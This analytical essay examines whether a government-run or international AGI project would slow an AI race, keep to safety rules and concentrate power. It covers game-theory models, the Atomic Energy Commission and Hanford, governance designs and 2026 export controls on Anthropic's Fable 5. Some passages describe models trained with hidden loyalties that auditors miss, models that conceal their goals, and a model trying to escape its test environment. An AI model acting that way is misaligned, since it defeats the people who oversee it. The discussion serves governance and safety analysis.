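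The Human Genome Project therefore gives some reason to hope that a public AI project would keep knowledge open, but also reason to doubt that it would slow a race. The genome project was publicly funded and had no product to sell, yet it sped up when a company entered the field. Its leaders had good reason to fear that the company would restrict access to the genome. Officials who fear that a company or a foreign state will control advanced AI could also hurry.

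### One Western project or several?

A single project would remove competitors instead of adding one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them.

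Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A monopoly would have weaker reasons to do any of this.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Merging the companies' compute would speed up American development, but a longer lead could leave more time for caution. Berg and Ho estimated that combining American compute would put the largest project about a year ahead of where it would otherwise be. If that turned a one-year lead over China into a two-year lead, the project could stop for 18 months to study a dangerous model and still be first. Forethought thinks the most valuable time to pause would be after AI has matched human abilities but before it has greatly exceeded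 them.

Belfield and Brundage both rely on this argument. Belfield expects an American-led alliance to have a clear lead because its members make nearly all the most advanced chips and employ many of the best researchers. Brundage argues that a large enough lead would protect against reckless outsiders, since a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely. He thinks that even a relatively reckless version of the merger he proposes might be safer than letting today's competition continue.

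But the people in charge would have to choose to use a lead to slow down. Forethought warns that pausing might be politically harder for a project justified by the need to beat China, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024, even with a bigger lead. The lead might also be smaller than expected, because a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas than several companies working separately. People who want slower AI development might welcome the slower progress, but it would also leave less time before China caught up.

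Forethought doubts that a single project is inevitable, which some supporters give as a reason for governments to start designing a good one now. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the market's revenue is more than twice the cost of training one model. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can involve itself in AI through defence contracts without merging developers.

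A company could still pull far ahead if AI automated its research. Forethought suggests that governments could require such a company to give others cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods).

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It has little confidence in this view and thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems true of race dynamics too. A civilian project that published clear conditions for pausing would affect the race very differently from one that promised to win it.

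### How would China respond?

In the model, China's response could cancel the benefit of a merger. Suppose the leader is American and the follower is Chinese, with a lead of 0.4 and an aversion of 0.8. A merger that widened the lead to 0.6 would raise the limit on the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.75. But if China merged its own developers, cut the lead back to 0.4, and came to see an American victory as no better than a disaster, the limit would fall to 0.4, making development less safe than before either merger.

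Forethought's best guess is that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Forethought accepts that it could be wrong about China, particularly if China cannot get enough chips to compete.

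Belfield assumes China can't win the race. His plan would continue the present restrictions on China buying or building the best chips. In his view, a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or make increasingly serious threats. He thinks an alliance would make negotiation easier than a national project would, because the allies would already need the safety information he wants to share with China. He ranks a purely national project below even private companies for avoiding a race and for keeping the peace.

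Brundage is less sure that the chip advantage will last. He describes China as rapidly building its own supply chain and thinks it could compete more directly within several years. His project would have more researchers, and could learn from published work around the world while keeping some of its own methods secret. He still hopes China will join, because a catastrophe would hurt it too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges the idea that China would tolerate a clear American lead. It starts from two assumptions that supporters of a national race make themselves: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a state would attack the American project, steal from it or race against it.

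They see three ways the United States might avoid this, and find fault with each. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction, chip purchases and recruitment would probably give it away. China might hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

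Katzke and Futerman also link the supposed military advantage to the difficulty of controlling the AI. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Such rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to work out how to control each more capable system. They might still succeed, but it would be inconsistent to promise both a sudden, decisive lead and plenty of time for testing.

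Katzke and Futerman think states could still avoid the race, because they face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting that case.

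Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back has an expected score of 10*p* and racing has an expected score of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

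The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. At 12, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman give a low score because they think the winner would face a serious risk of war, of losing control of its AI, or of losing its democracy. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could control superintelligence and use it well would give a much higher score. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it would be to win, and a better understanding of China wouldn't settle that.

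The danger of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to stop competitors from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which they race however large the catastrophe would be, because the harm from coming second removes the benefit of waiting. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

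What a government says about its project could affect whether the project slows the race or speeds it up. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, announcing a national project to beat a rival could help push that rival into racing when it otherwise might not have.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objects to a race with China even if the United States would win. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called the Commission's proposal a "suicide race". He argues that an AI better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research and could improve itself extremely quickly. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system, so the first country to build it would endanger itself too. He would prefer the United States to build "Tool AI" for purposes such as science,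 industry and defence.

If Tegmark is right, a bigger lead is useful only if someone can use the extra time to solve the problem of control, or uses it to stop. He claims that the leading experts agree with him about control, whereas Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided on how difficult it will be. He also doesn't discuss how China would respond to an American project. This omission matters less to his argument than to the others, because he thinks the race would end badly whoever won. But his reasoning implies that if the United States held back and China did not, Americans would face the same disaster. His objection is therefore a stronger argument for an agreement with China than for American restraint alone.

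### What the two governments have done so far

The United States has not merged its AI companies, so nobody has seen how China would respond. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

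These contacts fit Katzke and Futerman's assumption that both governments understand that advanced AI matters to their security. They also count against the view that the two governments can't discuss it at all. But an incident channel and a dialogue don't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's work. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. A Chinese official estimating the chance of American restraint would have little reason to raise that estimate.

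An agreement would need verification, which Katzke and Futerman think is feasible. They draw on research by political scientists who found that arms control often fails because inspectors would learn too many other secrets. It works better when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They accept that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

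The first condition already looks doubtful. Companies own the largest American data centres and use them for commercial models, so a very large site is not in itself evidence of a superintelligence project. A single public project could make verification easier by moving all frontier training to a few known sites with their own inspectors. Belfield adds that if the project's members increased their investment step by step, they would find it harder to hide a second project of similar size. A parallel laboratory would not have this advantage, because China would still have to worry about what the private companies were building.

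## Would a government hold its own project to strict rules?

Many supporters of a public project assume that a government laboratory would find it easier than a company to delay a model for extra tests, since it has no shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a further advantage in a single American project, which could decide which dangers must halt development without worrying that a less careful company would profit by ignoring them.

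A public owner would escape the pressures these arguments describe, but governments have their own reasons to hurry, including elections, prestige and war. A government that owned the laboratory would also have to enforce safety rules against itself. Public bodies already run power stations, hospitals, waterworks and nuclear sites under such rules, and their records give some idea of what to expect.

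### Public bodies and pollution law

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same US laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used government records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for size, local poverty, state, earlier violations and other factors.

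Public facilities broke the rules somewhat more often, and regulators fined them less often when they did.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% of the average rate) | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation in a year | About 1 percentage point more likely (20% of the average rate) | Yes |
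| Drinking-water health violations | 0.02 more a year (14% of the average) | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 0.18 more a year (29% of the average) | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals had a serious clean-air violation in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. Two of the three differences in enforcement could easily be due to chance, although Konisky and Teodoro give them some weight because their data cover nearly every such facility.

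Konisky and Teodoro's explanation fits the condition for obeying a grant's rules, *p* × *L* > *c*. For a public body, the cost of complying (*c*) is often higher, because its managers have to win political support for the money. The chance of a penalty (*p*) is lower, because regulators sympathise with fellow officials or depend on the services they provide. The loss (*L*) is also smaller, because a fine on a national laboratory mostly moves public money from one account to another, whereas a fine on a company is paid by its shareholders. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close a public body. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy.

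A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. In the 1970s, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to complete the Tellico Dam despite a law protecting endangered species. It lost in court, and Congress then exempted the dam. A president who considered an AI laboratory vital to national security could ask Congress for a similar exemption, and would probably have more influence there than a regional power company.

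The comparison with frontier AI has limits. Of the 4,329 facilities that Konisky and Teodoro count as public, only 137 are federal, and most of the rest belong to local governments. A small city may neglect its water tests because it can't afford more staff, which shouldn't be a problem for a laboratory with billions of dollars. When Konisky and Teodoro extended their clean-air analysis to a much wider range of industries, the difference in violations between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. The companies they studied also faced the same binding rules as the public bodies, whereas frontier developers face far fewer. A public laboratory that occasionally broke its rules might therefore still be more careful than a company that had very few.

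Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found a larger problem with water pollution. Public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, though many of the facilities the Act covers are municipal sewage works. Privatisation is one possible remedy, but governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

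### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent for a government that developed, promoted and regulated a dangerous technology. It took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in 1947. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and these duties conflicted. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but he reported to the same commissioners who were promoting nuclear power. The regulators also relied on the reactor development division for safety research, and the head of that division was more interested in a new type of reactor than in accidents at existing ones. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the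 emergency cooling water escaped through the same break that had drained the mock reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts doubted that its rules on emergency cooling were adequate.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. Critics had complained about the conflict of interest for years, but safety was not the only motive for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted one agency to develop every form of energy, and he hoped that a separate regulator would license reactors faster. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived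 in the NRC.

The NRC received almost no authority over weapons plants, so the agencies that needed the plutonium continued to judge whether its production was safe. Contractors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium for the government from 1944 to 1987. In December 1949 the site deliberately released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to help the military practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories. The operators did this by processing fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual period of about three months. People living nearby didn't find out until 1986. Hanford's underground tanks have also leaked around a million gallons of radioactive waste. Davies and Probst call the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country.

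Outside oversight of US nuclear weapons plants came late. Until a federal court ruled against it in 1984, the Department of Energy argued that ordinary hazardous-waste law did not cover its plants. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that inspects the sites. The department must let the board in and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them.

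The US Navy is an important exception. It has designed, run and regulated its own reactors for more than seventy years, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. The programme's director normally serves for eight years, long enough to be responsible for the results of their decisions, and the crews live next to the reactors. The Navy has also had decades to refine one well-understood kind of machine, whereas a frontier laboratory would be building something new every year.

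Public ownership therefore seems to matter less than secrecy, urgency and who can stop the work. A classified race to superintelligence would resemble Hanford in all three respects. A civilian laboratory that published its safety tests would be closer to the reactors the NRC oversees, provided someone outside the laboratory could refuse it permission to proceed.

### Who could direct the models?

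Even a project that never had an accident would give great power to whoever controlled its models. In an American project like the one Aschenbrenner predicts, the people in control might include the president, a few defence officials, the project's director and the engineers with access to the model weights.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy. Today, someone attempting a coup needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. A leader whose AI systems could replace them might no longer need their consent. The people running an AI project could also secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the army might later install those models in its drones. Or they could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

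They illustrate this with an imaginary American project in 2030. The director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later model. Outside experts test the models but miss this loyalty because nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots surround the White House on the director's orders.

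The scenario shows why Davidson and colleagues think a single project is riskier than several. If one project is far ahead, no outsider has the expertise to audit it, and the government and army depend on it for all their most advanced AI. If several companies were at a similar level, the army could buy from more than one and use one company's models to check another's. An engineer who objected to an order could leave for a competitor.

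A private company can also refuse the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors, so a refusal may not stop the government, but the dispute did become public. A government laboratory would have much less freedom to refuse an order, and its staff might commit a crime by revealing it.

One reply is that the public has few checks on private developers either. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models. Davidson and colleagues largely agree. They think the head of a company could easily demand unrestricted access to its best models, and when they wrote, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. They also expect the number of frontier developers to fall. If AI fully automated AI research, one company could pull far ahead. Davidson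 gives a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months.

A government project would at least answer to elected politicians, courts and official auditors. But it would also put the army and a frontier laboratory, which a president and a company now control separately, under one chain of command. This seems a good reason to keep them apart unless merging them would greatly reduce some other danger, which is roughly what Davidson and colleagues recommend.

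Their argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. The technical part has better evidence. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. In one experiment, the teams that could inspect the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor would therefore need the kind of information that a secret project would be most reluctant to share.

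### Safety rules for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it goes ahead. She says she has four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, be willing to abandon the race if the results are discouraging, and plan from the start for what to do with the AI if it succeeds. She proposes seven safety features to put these priorities into practice.

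| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a listed capability appears. Staff can challenge decisions through a representative who keeps their names secret. |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can briefly halt a training run, but a longer halt needs senior approval. |
| Board | Civilian experts with powers granted by Congress approve large training runs and the internal use of new models. |
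| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work. Another estimates the chance of a catastrophe. |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track other countries' progress and plan for crises. |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. |
| Plan for automated research | The Board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work. |

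Suppose an engineer sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its test environment. She could tell the duty officer to stop the run immediately. Within an hour she would have to justify the stop to the audit and risk teams. If they took the threat seriously, it would go to the Board and a senior official a few hours later, and the Board would decide whether training could resume. Toyota gives its factory workers similar authority to stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

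The project would also need permission at fixed points: before the main stage of training, after it, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the Board would have to accept it. Similarly, the NRC requires a company that wants to build a reactor to show that it expects a severe core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

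Hastings-Woodhouse wants the geopolitics division to be separate from the people building the AI, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The limits on automated research are also meant to keep human supervision manageable. If automated researchers made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing the work to supervise it as closely as before.

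She concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to stop before building AGI and wait for better science. If the government had founded the project to beat China, it would then have to choose between following the rules and pursuing that goal.

### A separate regulator

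The 1974 split suggests that the people who decide whether a model is safe should work for a different agency from the people who build it. Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would partly separate the two groups. She models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Unlike that board, hers could forbid the project to proceed, much as the NRC can refuse to license a reactor.

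Qualified members would be hard to find, because there is no established profession of AI safety assessor and a single project might already employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from government testing bodies and independent research groups. Recruiting would be easier for a government that only ran a laboratory alongside private companies, because it could also hire from those companies.

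An international project would need to settle which regulator had authority over it, since international organisations usually have some immunity from national law. CERN dealt with this by signing an agreement in 2010 with the French and Swiss radiation-safety authorities.

### Shared control

Another way to restrain one government is to make it share control with others. At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing Council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has no more votes than Bulgaria. Most questions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so with 25 members voting, any nine could block it.

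The United States would be unlikely to put its leading AI companies under a body in which it had one vote out of 25. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar suggest an alternative in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, the satellite network that Brundage also mentions as a model, gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from its partners. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members did not agree within 60 days.

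The partners started with 39.9 per cent of the votes between them. Members with more than 27.4 per cent, over two-thirds of the partners' votes, had to withhold their support to block an important decision. After 60 days, the threshold rose to more than 31.4 per cent, or nearly four-fifths. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, exactly enough to let the United States proceed at that point without any European votes. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

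If an AI project copied these rules, America's partners could not order a pause, because they would never have a majority without America. But if every large training run needed a vote beforehand, they could block a run by withholding support. The rules would therefore be much safer if the project had to stop by default and needed a vote to continue.

MacAskill and Hadshar see Intelsat as evidence that a country with a commanding lead may choose to share control. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The members signed the interim agreements only two years after Congress passed the founding law, partly because they postponed some of the hardest questions. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent. The US government had expected to lose influence over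 time, and accepted this in return for control of the early decisions.

That bargain would be riskier for America's partners in AI. If the early decisions produced superintelligence under American control, those partners might be unable to make Washington keep its promise to share power later. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open how to enforce such commitments and how to divide the votes. They also say the partners' role in making chips would give those countries more bargaining power than they had over satellites.

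In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (also published by Forethought as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*), MacAskill (2026) offers a more concrete design, which he describes as work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. He argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would win every vote that needed only a simple majority, so the protection against dictatorship depends on which decisions need more than that, and on his proposal to divide control of the chips and model weights among the members.

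*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a looser arrangement, in which governments would set the rules and people around the world would own shares in one or more AI companies. This would spread the profits more widely and be easier to start, but small shareholders rarely have much say in how a company is run. The arrangement would also be less effective at stopping a dangerous training run than a vote on each run.

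### If the government itself wants speed

A separate regulator can be weaker than it looks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Faster approval isn't necessarily less safe, and many people in the industry thought the NRC was needlessly slow. But Trump also told the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, so the department that promotes nuclear power again decides whether those reactors are safe.

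A president in a hurry could treat an AI project's rules the same way. The features that rely on the project's own leaders would probably fail first, because a director under pressure could ignore dissenting staff, replace the auditors or change what counts as a dangerous capability. The Board would last longer, since only Congress could abolish it, but the president could nominate members who shared his sense of urgency. The verification project and the crisis plans would probably survive because they wouldn't delay the AI project, but that also means they would do little to slow a reckless one.

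Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards they propose. They recommend adopting them early, before anyone has a clear opportunity to seize power and a reason to object. They also recommend sharing information about the most capable models with legislators from all the main parties, so that no official can quietly change how the government uses the models.

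Congress could use the kind of leverage over the project that NIH has over universities. It could pay for the laboratory in instalments and release each one only after an independent board had certified the tests on the previous model. A breach would then put the whole next budget at risk, a much more serious loss than a fine paid with public money. The president could not waive the condition alone, but Congress could if it feared losing to China.

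Washington would find it harder to overrule foreign partners if they held something the project needed, such as half of the chips or part of the key to the encrypted weights. They would still have to be willing to use that power and, as under Belfield's plan, they might fear losing access to the models. If they were as frightened of China as the Americans were, they would probably vote with Washington.

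## Could a government get the same influence without running a laboratory?

A government that leaves frontier development to companies doesn't have to police itself. It could use the law against them, take shares in them, or agree on limits with other governments and send inspectors. These methods differ in what a government can stop or require, how quickly it can act, how much it pays, and whether the companies must be on its own territory.

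### How Washington switched off Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of customers. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

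The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific program and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

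The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. It had previously sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

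Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also treated using a model as an export, although people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights or code. The department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

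A week later the government lifted the controls, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, work on standards for later models, and report any malicious use to officials, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

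This result closely resembles a funding condition, because Anthropic accepted rules in return for something the government could withdraw. In this case, that was permission to sell its best models, which was worth far more to the company than any likely grant. The government spent almost nothing. It also didn't need to win in court, because an order can do a great deal of damage in 18 days even if a judge might overturn it after a year.

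This power is limited, though. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Fable 5 had something close to one, because customers could reach it only through servers that Anthropic could cut off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have recalled them. A company that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and nothing in the order prevented Anthropic's American staff from training a more capable model. The commitments that resulted from the order are also vague compared with NIH's rules on who must approve which experiment.

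Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. He notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If companies conclude that officials punish firms they dislike, they may put more effort into friendly relations with Washington than into testing their models.

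### What can the EU and Illinois do?

European customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their governments could not restore it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The EU, by contrast, has the power to decide what companies may sell in Europe.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its ordinary interface, or access to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. These enforcement powers began to apply in August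 2026.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion. Some companies might rather pay this than let a competitor get ahead. Exclusion from the European market would be a much stronger threat. The same rules apply to every competitor that sells in Europe, which partly solves the problem that a company might accept a delay only if the others did too.

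The Commission will probably act more slowly than Lutnick did, because it has to gather evidence and hear the company's side. The Act also largely leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could train a dangerous model in California and use it internally. If the company withdrew from Europe, the EU would lose both access to the model and its leverage over the developer. The size of the EU market makes withdrawing expensive, but a country of five million people would have much less chance of imposing such rules alone.

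Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. None of the leading developers has its headquarters there, so the state's influence, like the EU's, depends on companies wanting to do business with its residents. Outside auditors can raise the chance of discovering a breach, which is where NIH's system is weak. But an audit doesn't stop a model unless someone who can penalise the company acts on the findings. Congress could also override the state's law.

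### Half the shares, or a twentieth

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of every large AI company. He introduced his bill on June 18, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its finance committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI or advanced robotics.

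American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that, under the tax, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to a public fund, leaving the existing owners with half of the company. The tax would apply to each class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose directors for each company's board. These directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare even when this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

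Half the votes are enough to block a proposal that needs a majority, but not enough to pass one. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on the boards. Suppose the managers want to release a model and the fund's directors want another month of tests. A tied board vote would stop the release if the board must approve it, but not if the managers may go ahead unless the board forbids it. In the second case, the fund would need the vote of at least one other director to stop the release. The bill makes that easier to get because its protection from lawsuits also covers other directors who agree with the fund.

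OpenAI's own offer is much smaller. In early talks with the Trump administration, it proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026). Other leading developers would give up similar stakes under the plan, but it was unclear whether they would agree. Avcioglu mentions no board seats or special votes. With 5 per cent of ordinary votes, the government would share in the profits but have very little control, because it would need the support of shareholders with another 45 per cent to block anything.

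A small stake can give a government control if the contract attaches a veto to it. The Trump administration has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government veto the release of a model. OpenAI's reported offer includes no such veto. The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

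The bill could also affect the race between AI companies. If one company delays a model and its competitors take $4 billion of its business, a fund that owns half of every company loses about as much on that company as it gains on the others. The fund would therefore have much less reason than ordinary shareholders to oppose the delay. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, and it is unclear whether this would rule out a joint delay for safety tests. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the fund's directors would have the same instructions at every company.

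### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when its own rules reduce the company's value. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The Sanders fund would have much more at risk. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. If the companies lost a tenth of their value, each person would eventually receive about $100 a year less, and voters might blame the regulator.

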